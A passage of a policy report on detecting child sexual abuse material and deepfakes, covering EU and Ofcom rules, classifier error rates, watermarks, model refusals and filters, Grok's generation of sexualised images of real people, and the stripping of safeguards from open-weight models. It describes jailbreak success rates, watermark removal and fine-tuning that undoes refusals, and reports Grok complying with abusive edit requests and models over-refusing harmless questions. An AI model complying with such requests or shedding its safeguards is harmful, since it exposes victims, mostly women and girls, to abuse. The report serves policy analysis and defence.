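The permanent rules have been under negotiation since the European Commission proposed them in 2022. That proposal included the scanning of encrypted messages. The anoni.net community (2026), in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, reports that negotiators have provisionally taken encrypted content out, although this could change before the final text. The main disagreement is now about unencrypted messages:

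- According to a leaked German diplomatic cable, at least nine member states want companies to be free to search for known material, new material and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes.
- The Parliament wants searches to cover known material only and to target specific users. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that it also insists on a judge's permission.

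The Parliament's position would rule out routine matching of everyone's messages, even against a list of confirmed abuse images. Supporters consider this limit proportionate because most users are under no suspicion. But matching is most useful for finding people whom nobody yet suspects, and a company can't name them to a judge in advance. The member states' broader version would also allow searches for newly generated images, but it would wrongly flag more innocent users.

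Negotiators are due to meet on 8 December. On 2 December, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that they had still not agreed on important points. If the talks fail, the interim rules will continue to apply until April 2028.

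## Detecting material that no database holds

Hash matching can block a picture only after someone has found and listed it. Even if a hotline lists a picture straight after it is first posted, matching cannot stop that first posting. It can therefore stop at most 99 per cent of the postings of a photograph that people share 100 times, and it cannot stop a fake nude that a blackmailer makes, sends to one victim and never uses again. Generative models are likely to produce many more of these single-use pictures, because making a new one takes little more effort than reposting an old one.

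Platforms can use classifiers to detect whether a new picture shows abuse. They can also look for signs that a model generated the picture, but those signs don't show whether it is harmful.

### From picture to score

Developers train a classifier on pictures that people have already labelled. Some of the pictures show abuse and the rest are harmless, preferably including the kinds most likely to cause confusion, such as adult pornography and family photographs from the beach. A neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, called an embedding. In a simple design, the classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

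z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until abuse pictures tend to score close to 1 and other pictures close to 0. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95.

The company then decides what to do at each score. It might hold back any picture above 0.95 until a reviewer has seen it, leave pictures between 0.7 and 0.95 online while they wait for review, and ignore the rest. Raising the cut-off usually improves precision, the share of flagged pictures that are harmful, but it lowers recall, the share of harmful pictures that the classifier flags.

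The probability that a picture with a score of 0.99 shows abuse depends on how common abuse is among the pictures being checked. Suppose that 99 per cent of pictures with this score show abuse in a test set where half of all pictures do. The score then multiplies the odds of abuse by 99. On a platform where one upload in 100,000 shows abuse, it raises the probability to only about 1 in 1,000.

### Who may train on abuse images

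Possessing CSAM is usually a crime, so researchers who want to detect it usually can't collect examples as most machine-learning researchers do. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out who may do what with the material, mainly under US law. They work at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a non-profit that develops child-protection software.

| | Hold CSAM | Train a detector on it | Generate it to test a model |
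|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers and providers | Generally no | Generally no | No |
| Hotlines such as NCMEC and the IWF | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Narrow exceptions allow a company, in certain cases, to extract embeddings from CSAM that it finds on its own service and train a detector on them. A hotline can also give a developer limited access to such material in a secure setting. The police have the widest legal powers but may lack the money or expertise to build detectors.

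Kale and colleagues consider these restrictions ethical and necessary, but point out that researchers therefore have no standard set of images for testing classifiers. Building such a set would also expose people to material that can cause lasting trauma.

The scarcity of data matters more as the material changes, because a classifier trained on old photographs may perform worse on generated images. The National Crime Agency, which leads British policing of serious and organised crime, told Ofcom that tests should include real, synthetic and partly synthetic images, as well as images whose origin nobody can determine. Its advice appears in Ofcom's *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026). Another respondent warned that a classifier trained to detect sexual extortion might label a request for CSAM as benign.

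One way to avoid training on abuse images is to combine a nudity detector with software that estimates the age of the people shown. Such a system is likely to have trouble with young-looking adults, and it can't distinguish abuse from a parent's photograph of a child in the bath.

### Published accuracy figures

Independent figures for abuse classifiers are scarce. *STRIKE* (2026), an overview of cybercrime, puts the accuracy of machine-learning detection of CSAM at 70 to 85 per cent, citing earlier work. A single accuracy figure is of little use here, because if one upload in 100,000 is harmful, a program that never flags anything is 99.999 per cent accurate.

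*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) reports a more informative test on a simpler task, finding any picture with a child in it. It compares automated methods on ordinary captioned pictures from the web. The best method that used both picture and caption found 93.9 per cent of the pictures with a child in them. It also flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without one, and only 35.2 per cent of the pictures it flagged had a child in them.

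These rates imply that about 17 per cent of the pictures showed a child. In every 10,000 pictures, the method would find about 1,580 of the 1,680 with children and wrongly flag about 2,900 others. That many false alarms may be acceptable to a developer cleaning training data, since each one only removes a harmless picture. On a platform, a false alarm could lead to an accusation against a user.

The method took 0.17 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics card. At that speed, a platform with 10 million uploads a day would need about 20 cards running continuously, which a large company could afford.

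Companies' own data don't establish how accurate the classifiers are. The European Commission's 2025 report on voluntary scanning gives some companies' error figures, but Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* quotes the Commission's admission that the "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning private messages, concludes that the EU should not make the scanning rules permanent. However, the lack of data doesn't show that the classifiers are inaccurate.

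### Ten million uploads

Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones:

- Correct alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are correct, even though both error rates look low. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours. The table shows how much the classifier would have to improve while still catching 95 of the 100 harmful uploads.

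| Innocent uploads flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 49% |

A company using an existing classifier could reach the lower rates only by raising the cut-off, which would usually make it miss more harmful uploads.

The same classifier's alarms are much more likely to be correct where harmful material is common. Suppose the platform runs it on 10,000 files from accounts that other users have reported, and 100 of these files are harmful. It would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be correct. Classifiers are therefore well suited to sorting user reports or the contents of a seized hard drive. Scanning everyone's uploads requires far better accuracy or a great deal of human review.

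False matches in hashing raise the same problem of scale, but a reviewer can often reject them quickly because the picture is obviously harmless. A classifier's false positives are harder to spot because they are innocent pictures that look like abuse.

### A father's medical photographs

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed a swelling in his toddler's groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers. Two days later Google disabled his account, and he lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number. The New York Times reported the case in August 2022.

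Google had also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained the contents of his account with a warrant. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account. The newspaper found a second father, in Texas, with a very similar story.

Google's classifier correctly detected a naked child's genitals in the pictures, but the pictures did not show the innocent reason for taking them. Human review did not prevent the mistake. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness, but they had neither the nurse's request nor the doctor's diagnosis.

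The lawyer Graham Smith makes a broader argument along these lines in SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025). He argues that software that analyses only a post and some data from the platform will always lack context, and that for many offences guilt depends on the missing information. His argument is strongest for fraud and threats. Much CSAM is unmistakable from the picture alone, so context matters mainly for images of nudity without sexual activity and of people whose age is unclear.

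### The British duty to look for unseen material

Ofcom's rules of 16 November 2026 include a duty to look for CSAM that has not been hashed. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the duty applies to large platforms and only to content that users share publicly. It would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves. The IWF welcomed the duty in the government's announcement, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (DCMS, 2026).

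Ofcom said it has no power to regulate people's devices, so the rules don't require scanning on phones. For encrypted chats, its guidance lets a platform judge a whole group by its profile picture, description or coded terms, if a British police report supports the judgement. Ofcom acknowledged that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". A company need not follow the rules if doing so would materially compromise a service's security, but high costs alone do not exempt it.

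Smith's main objection to the 2025 draft was that platforms would choose their own acceptable error rates. Ofcom told them to strike an "appropriate balance" between precision and recall, taking into account how common the illegal content was, how many alarms were false and how well they could identify the false ones. It also told them to minimise mistaken reports to the police. But it set no maximum for false alarms, and people would have to review only an appropriate share of what the software flagged. Another automated system could apparently check the rest.

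Two similar platforms could therefore treat the same lawful picture differently. Smith argued that users could not predict what would happen to their posts, and that a court could not judge whether the interference with free expression was proportionate. SCL quotes Ofcom as acknowledging that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services. Smith accepted that Ofcom was in a difficult position, because it must also avoid dictating a particular technology.

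The example of 10 million uploads supports part of Ofcom's case. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how much harmful material a service carries, so a fixed minimum would be unfair to services with very little. This problem applies less to a limit on the share of innocent pictures that a classifier may flag, which Ofcom could set and check.

### Minimum standards of accuracy

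Ofcom can use a Technology Notice to make a service use a particular detection tool only if the tool has been accredited against minimum standards of accuracy approved by the government. In its *Technology notices consultation*, Ofcom asked whether accreditation should consist of an audit alone or also include independent performance testing. In May 2026 it backed the audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

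Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) explains how the audit would work. The developer answers a series of questions and submits evidence. Each answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and nothing if it is missing or misleading. The assessor converts the points to a score out of 100. A tool needs at least 80 for its performance metrics and at least 40 for each of the other objectives.

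It also needs at least 60 for each of four principles: technical performance (T), fairness (F), robustness (R) and maintainability (M). Finally, its overall score must reach 60:

overall score = 0.3T + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.1M

The last condition is redundant. If all four scores are at least 60, their weighted average must be too.

The draft requires the developer to have measured the tool's false positive rate and shown that the results make it suitable for its intended use, but it sets no maximum rate. A tool that flags one innocent picture in 1,000 and another that flags one in 100,000 could both pass if their developers document and justify the results well enough.

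The NCA wanted stricter testing, with a stated ratio of illegal to harmless images. It suggested that testing every tool on the same real CSAM could build trust, and asked who could lawfully supply and store such a collection. Ofcom declined to require particular test sets because, if developers ran the tests themselves, it would have no easy way to know whether they had done so honestly. That is a fair reason not to rely on a prescribed test set, but it is also an argument for independent testing.

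Cost is one obstacle to independent testing. The consultancy PUBLIC estimated in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025) that a scheme with independent testing would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million to set up and £340,000 to £1.1 million a year to run. It estimated that a scheme using only audits would cost £233,000 to £1.8 million to set up and £146,000 to £628,000 a year to run. The legal obstacles may be harder to overcome. Few organisations are legally allowed to handle CSAM, and the testers would need a secure facility and formal agreements with whoever supplied the images.

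Of the more than 800 consultation responses that Ofcom (2026) received, 782 came from an Open Rights Group campaign in support of end-to-end encryption. Campaigners wanted accreditation to cover the security risks of scanning as well as its accuracy. Ofcom replied that it would consider those risks before issuing a notice to a particular service, once it knew how that service would use the tool. It must also obtain an expert report and decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate.

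The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. Martin reports that Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools by mid-November. In May, responding to concerns about technical limitations, Ofcom had conceded that suitable technology "may not currently exist".

### Marks that record a picture's origin

AI companies can label what their models produce. C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, does this with signed metadata. The service that generates a picture attaches a record of how it was made and a cryptographic hash of its contents. The service signs the record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the corresponding public key. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches. Editing programs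 that support the standard can add their own signed entries.

A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata, and many platforms strip metadata from uploads. So although a valid C2PA signature is good evidence of where a picture came from, a missing one shows almost nothing about its origin.

A watermark is more durable because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID, for example, changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, but a matching detector can find the changes. Google designed it to survive cropping, filters and compression.

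A simplified watermark shows how this is possible. Suppose the mark carries 48 bits, and the detector accepts a picture if at least 41 of them are correct. In an unmarked picture, each bit has an even chance of being correct. The probability of a false detection is:

[C(48, 41) + C(48, 42) + … + C(48, 48)] ÷ 2⁴⁸ ≈ 1 in 3.2 million

C(48, 41) is the number of ways to choose 41 bits out of 48. If compression leaves each bit with a 90 per cent chance of being correct, an average of about 43 will be correct and the detector will usually still find the mark. If heavier editing reduces that chance to 75 per cent, the average falls to 36 and the detector will usually miss it.

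Deliberate removal is harder for a watermark to withstand. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed at least 93 per cent of the watermarks made by one relatively robust method, whereas the conventional attacks they tested removed no more than 3 per cent. They did not test SynthID.

Metadata and watermarks are currently least dependable for the open-weight models that the offenders described by the IWF prefer. People who run these models themselves can leave out any program that adds metadata or a watermark after the model generates an image. Some developers have instead trained a model to put a watermark in every image it generates, but further training can weaken or erase this behaviour. Kale and colleagues want research into models whose quality drops sharply if someone fine-tunes them to remove the watermark.

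### What a mark is useful for

A provenance mark shows where an image came from, but not whether it is harmful. A generated picture of a lighthouse may carry one, and a photograph of a child being abused usually won't. AI-generated CSAM is illegal in Britain and many other countries, so a platform can remove an abuse picture without knowing who or what made it.

Marks are more useful to the police, who have to decide whether a picture shows a child in danger now. They could also help developers and regulators find out which models produce abuse images. But partly edited pictures complicate both uses. Kale and colleagues note that offenders use AI to alter existing CSAM, which makes it hard to tell whether a picture shows current abuse, a victim police have already rescued, or a fake.

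If someone alters a picture of real abuse with an AI tool, a mark showing that AI was used could be correct and still mislead an investigator into treating the abuse as synthetic. This is a realistic danger because many of NCMEC's reports concern people who put existing CSAM through AI tools. Kale and colleagues recommend marks that show which parts of a picture a model has changed.

### Detectors that don't need a mark

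Other programs try to recognise generated pictures by traces that models leave unintentionally, such as unusual noise or repeated patterns in fine texture. Developers train these programs on many photographs and generated pictures. Compression can destroy the traces, and a new model may leave different ones.

Laboratory results are a poor guide to how well detectors work on deepfakes in circulation. Chandra and colleagues (2025) built a test, Deepfake-Eval-2024, from deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024. On a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake, open-source detectors scored 45 per cent lower for images and 50 per cent lower for video than on earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

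Desmarais (2026) reports that human judgement is becoming less reliable too. A detector's result can help investigators decide which pictures to examine first, but abandoning the search for a child because of that result would be risky.

### Generated text

Text detectors look for patterns in word choice and sentence structure that are more common in model output than in human writing. An early detector, released by OpenAI in January 2023, recognised only 26 per cent of AI-written text in the company's own test and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. By 2025 the best detectors had improved greatly. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* found error rates close to zero for one commercial product, although other detectors did much worse.

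Text can also carry a watermark. Google's SynthID for text uses a secret key to slightly favour some words over equally suitable ones, and a detector with the key looks for the resulting pattern. A short message contains too few word choices to give a clear result, and translation or thorough rewriting can remove the pattern. As with pictures, someone running an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

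Even a perfect detector of AI-generated content would be of limited use against fraud, because a bank may use AI to write a genuine warning to its customers and a criminal can write a convincing scam by hand. A message is usually fraudulent because it contains a false claim, a link to a fake website or a request for money, and the platform may need outside information to recognise the fraud. In November 2026, Ofcom dropped its plan to require automatic fraud detection. According to Martin, Ofcom had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect CSAM images.

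Propaganda presents a similar difficulty. A model can reword one message thousands of times, so a search for copies finds nothing. A text detector might then show that hundreds of supposedly independent accounts all post machine-written material, which would be a good reason to investigate them. Their posting times, shared links and registration details may reveal more about who runs the campaign. A platform also has to judge a post's purpose to decide whether it is terrorist content. One respondent told Ofcom that this requires careful review in context because there is no standard definition.

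## Refusals and filters, in hosted models and in open ones

A platform's classifier has to pick out a few harmful pictures from millions of uploads, usually without knowing why anyone made them. The company that runs an image generator can act before the picture exists, and it can check the user's instruction and any photograph the user supplied. It can train the model to refuse, put filters around it, or both.

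### How a language model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict how a text will continue, whatever the subject. They then train it on example conversations in which harmful requests get a short refusal and harmless ones get a useful answer.

Most developers go on to use reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, explain, people rate the model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. In the usual version, a second model learns to predict what people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and developers adjust the scores to fit this formula:

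P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a refusal scores 2 and a compliant answer to the same harmful request scores −1, the difference is 3, so about 95 per cent of people should prefer the refusal. Further training makes the model more likely to give high-scoring answers. A penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour helps preserve its other abilities.

This training changes how likely the model is to comply but leaves most of its knowledge in place. An unusual request may also be too unlike the training examples to trigger a refusal. Developers therefore invent attacks and train the model to resist them. Bengio and colleagues report that this adversarial training has improved but that attackers routinely find new ways around it. One study that invited the public to attack language models collected more than 60,000 successful attempts.

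### Why image generators rely on filters

Many image generators start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a list of numbers that represents the prompt. This process always produces a picture, so the generator can't refuse a request in words, as a language model can. The developer has to put the check for misuse somewhere else.

In a chatbot, a language model often reads the request first and can decline to pass it to the image generator. Some newer models produce both text and pictures, and developers can train these to refuse directly. Most services also run separate filters on the prompt, any uploaded photograph and the finished picture.

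The filter supplied with the first public version of Stable Diffusion in 2022 shows how simple an output filter can be. It converts the finished picture into a list of numbers, x, and compares this with 17 stored lists, c₁ to c₁₇, which represent sexual concepts. It blocks the picture if, for any of them:

(x · cᵢ) ÷ (‖x‖ ‖cᵢ‖) > tᵢ

The left side measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated content. The cut-off for each concept is tᵢ. The developers had not documented what the filter covered, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked it out in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that it did not cover violence at all.

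### One request to a hosted service

Suppose the teenager from the earlier example uploads the yearbook photograph to a hosted image editor and asks it to undress the classmate. A well-protected service would have several chances to stop him:

1. **Account.** The service checks whether it has already banned or restricted this user.
2. **Upload.** Hash matching would normally stop a known abuse picture here, but the yearbook photograph isn't on any list, so it passes.
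3. **Request.** A classifier assesses the instruction together with the photograph. A change of clothes may be innocent in a shop's catalogue and abusive in a picture of a schoolgirl, so the words alone aren't enough.
4. **Model.** If a language model handles the request, it may refuse.
5. **Output.** Another classifier checks the finished picture for nudity and apparent age before the user can see it.
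6. **Follow-up.** Staff review what the filters flagged. They can close the account, report the user and correct the filters if something got through.

A correction takes effect for every user at once, because the company runs the only copy of the model.

Bengio and colleagues call the use of several safeguards "defence-in-depth". Imagine that the request filter misses 10 per cent of harmful requests, the model complies with 20 per cent of those it receives, and the output filter misses 10 per cent of harmful pictures. If the failures are independent, the share that gets through all three is:

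0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

In practice, a request that one safeguard misses is often hard for the others to catch too. If all three missed the same requests, 1 in 10 would get through, and the extra layers would add nothing. The real figure for such a service would probably fall in between.

### How often attackers get through

Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time. The rate had been falling slightly. The tests measured prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model input designed to get around its safeguards, and didn't cover sexual images.

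A 50 per cent success rate over ten attempts is compatible with a high rate of blocking. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, then:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.067

The safeguards would stop about 93 per cent of individual attempts. With three attempts, an attacker would succeed about 19 per cent of the time, and with 100 attempts almost always. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why account bans matter. A service that notices repeated attempts and closes the account early gives an attacker far fewer chances.

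Dedicated filters can do much better than this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained to screen requests and answers about chemical weapons. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attacks, 86 per cent succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4 per cent against a protected one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) describes a successor that needs less computing power. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and the paper reports strong protection against attacks that work on many different questions.

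Those results come from a narrow subject on which Anthropic had concentrated its efforts. Intimate images are harder to filter in one respect, because the same edit can be acceptable or abusive depending on who is in the photograph and whether they agreed.

### Refusing harmless requests

Refusals and filters produce false positives when they block something harmless. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 250 safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program that has stopped responding. Llama 2, an open-weight language model that Meta released in 2023, refused 38 per cent of the safe questions outright when run with its original instructions.

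That figure is now old, and it came from deliberately difficult questions. Excess refusals can be much rarer in ordinary use. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24 per cent more computation. The 2026 version refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. A filter for sexual content may well make more mistakes, because swimwear shops, artists and health educators have legitimate reasons to make pictures that resemble what it is meant to block.

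These errors usually do less damage than those of a classifier that scans uploads. Someone whose harmless request fails is annoyed and may go to another service, but normally no one accuses them of a crime. The consequences are more serious if the service also closes the account or reports the user, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for those steps than for a refusal.

Harmful requests can also make up a much larger share of what a generator receives than harmful pictures do of a platform's uploads, which makes a filter's alarms more reliable. If a service receives 50,000 image requests and 3 per cent are abusive, a filter that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest would stop 1,425 abusive requests and 485 harmless ones. About three in four of its blocks would be correct.

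### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

By May 2025, people were already using Grok to replace women's clothes in photographs with bikinis or lingerie. xAI added new image-editing features to X in December, and by the end of the month there was a wave of such pictures. A user only had to reply to someone's photograph with a short instruction. Some users asked for sexualised poses, and others asked for blood and bruises.

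Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain how deepfakes made with Grok on X differed from earlier ones. Previously, someone had to find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph, generate the fake in private and then post it elsewhere. On X, the tool and the photograph were already in the same place, and generating the picture also published it, so there was no separate upload for another company to check.

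According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok typically refused to generate nudes but complied when users asked it to put the people in their photographs in revealing clothes. Much of the abuse was therefore within the system's rules, and enforcing those rules more accurately would not have stopped it.

As criticism grew, X said through Grok's own account that the images were "isolated cases" and that it had fixed a failure in its safeguards. heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* reports that Grok still kept producing such images. Material on Grok's separate website was more extreme. It included realistic sexual videos, some apparently showing minors, and people could find them through Google.

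#### Counting the images

The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh examined the pictures that Grok's account posted on X over 24 hours in early January. She counted about 6,700 images an hour that Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) describes as sexually suggestive or nudifying.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images it estimated Grok had made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sample (65 per cent) as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the resulting estimate of about 3 million sexualised images. That averages roughly 11,400 an hour, well above Oh's figure for a single day. The two counts may have used different definitions or covered different sets of images.

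Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. This corresponds to about 100 pictures in the sample, so the estimate is less certain than the total. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as CSAM, but CCDH's category was sexualised images of children. Whether each one is illegal depends on the picture and on national law.

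#### What changed

X first restricted access to paying subscribers, on 9 January. Payment makes users easier to identify, which may deter some of them, but the restriction doesn't stop the model from making abusive pictures.

On 14 January, X said it would block edits worldwide if they showed "real people in revealing clothing". It would also block newly generated pictures of this kind in countries where they were illegal. Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app was still undressing people in photographs after the change. On 19 March, the image generator on Grok's website and app became available only to paying subscribers.

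Fontana and colleagues provide the best evidence of what happened next. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the pictures could still be retrieved for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human annotator then confirmed that in 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of those with retrievable pictures, someone had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of these cases, the users presented themselves as the person shown and may have consented. Excluding them lowers the share to 2.94 per cent.

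| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Suggestive or nudified images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 an hour |
| CCDH | 11 days | Sexualised images of adults and children | 65% of the sample, or about 3 million in total |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which Grok met an explicit request for a sexualised image of a real person | About 3% |

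The figures of 65 and 3 per cent from before and after X's changes aren't directly comparable, because CCDH counted sexualised images, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted conversations and required an explicit request. The 3 per cent figure also leaves out 1,436 conversations whose pictures had become inaccessible, possibly because users or X had removed them. If all of these had contained an abusive image, the share would have been 5.8 per cent. A large fall since early January is still likely, but these studies can't show its size or how much of it was due to the new filters, the paywall or fading interest.

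The restriction announced in January was far from complete. Abusive images appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day just over 6 per cent of the conversations contained them. About 81 per cent of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls. Three-quarters of the abusive conversations involved at least two kinds of edit, and many of the edits would have looked harmless on their own. Fontana and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to assess the whole conversation, including the photographs, not just the latest instruction.

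Their data also suggest that X rarely banned accounts. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for 20 per cent of the cases, or about 34 each. If X had banned every user after their first confirmed case, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45 per cent, provided that no banned user returned under another name. Bans could probably have prevented more, because the researchers saw only a sample of each user's requests.

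International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported in June 2026 that explicit material was still available on Grok's platform. Removing existing pictures is a separate task from preventing new ones, and a company that hosts the model and its output is responsible for both tasks.

#### What regulators did

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines reacted fastest, blocking Grok between 10 and 16 January. All three restored access by 1 February, Malaysia after X added safety measures and the Philippines after xAI promised to remove certain tools. A block gives a government leverage within days, but it also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot for other purposes.

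Investigations have taken much longer. Ofcom opened one on 12 January into whether X had protected British users from intimate image abuse, CSAM and pornography accessible to children. It found that accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults could access some pornography behind age checks (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). X corrected the problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had not yet decided whether X had broken the law, and aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

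The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle points out that X has published three annual risk reports under the Act and that none mentions Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The investigation was still open in early December, whereas Canada's Privacy Commissioner had found in June that Grok had violated Canadian privacy law.

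The EU has also adopted a ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or CSAM. The version provisionally agreed in May covers systems built for this purpose and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second category could include a general-purpose chatbot such as Grok. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*).

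Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban and would prefer vigorous enforcement of existing law. She argues that xAI removed Grok's safeguards, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. She cites reports that, according to internal documents, the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users. If those reports are accurate, the company could technically control every request but had too few people to do it well.

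Because X hosts Grok, it could change the model's behaviour for all users within days, without their cooperation. But hosting gave the company no strong reason to do so before the public and several governments objected.

### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can include the same filters and train the same refusals. But whoever runs the model controls the whole system, so the safeguards work only as long as that person leaves them in place.

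Filters are the easiest safeguards to remove, because users can switch them off with minor changes to the code. Image models depend heavily on filters, so many have little protection left without them.

A trained refusal is part of the weights, so removing it takes a little more work. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a 2023 experiment that undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing, and another that needed only about 100 training examples. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that cost was not a major obstacle even then.

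*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of removing safeguards from two families of 2024 language models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, using questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks. On the biological questions, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests. With the safeguards removed, the models complied with up to 95 per cent. Fine-tuning on 51 examples was enough to raise compliance sharply.

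The models' knowledge hardly changed. In a separate multiple-choice test on related biology, their accuracy was about the same before and after. To combine the two results, Dombrowski and colleagues used a simple measure:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

A model with 85 per cent accuracy scores about 0.04 at 5 per cent compliance and about 0.81 at 95 per cent. The safety gap is the difference between a model's scores before and after its safeguards are removed. It was wider for larger models, which had more knowledge. The measure is only a proxy, because the multiple-choice questions were harmless and a model that does well on them may still give poor answers to dangerous requests.

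After fine-tuning removed the safeguards, the models' answers to harmless questions usually scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower for quality, although the loss was smaller in larger models. Another removal method, which involved no further training, left the quality almost unchanged.

These experiments tested text about weapons and hacking, so the percentages don't carry over to sexual images. The underlying weakness still applies, because a refusal suppresses an ability without removing it. Developers have also tried to make models forget harmful knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo the forgetting. They consider it more promising to filter the training data so that the ability never develops.

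People can even remove safeguards by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. A business that adapts an open model for customer service might end up with weaker refusals than the original developer tested. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety evaluation of the original model provides little information about the versions other people derive from it.

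Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers have removed safeguards this way too. But the company can inspect the training data, notice suspicious use and withdraw the altered model. The developer of an open model can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights.

Safeguards in open models still protect people from coming across harmful output unintentionally, and they may deter a curious teenager who doesn't want to learn how to alter a model. They are a poor defence against anyone more determined, because once one person removes a safeguard and shares the altered model, others can download it without any technical skill.

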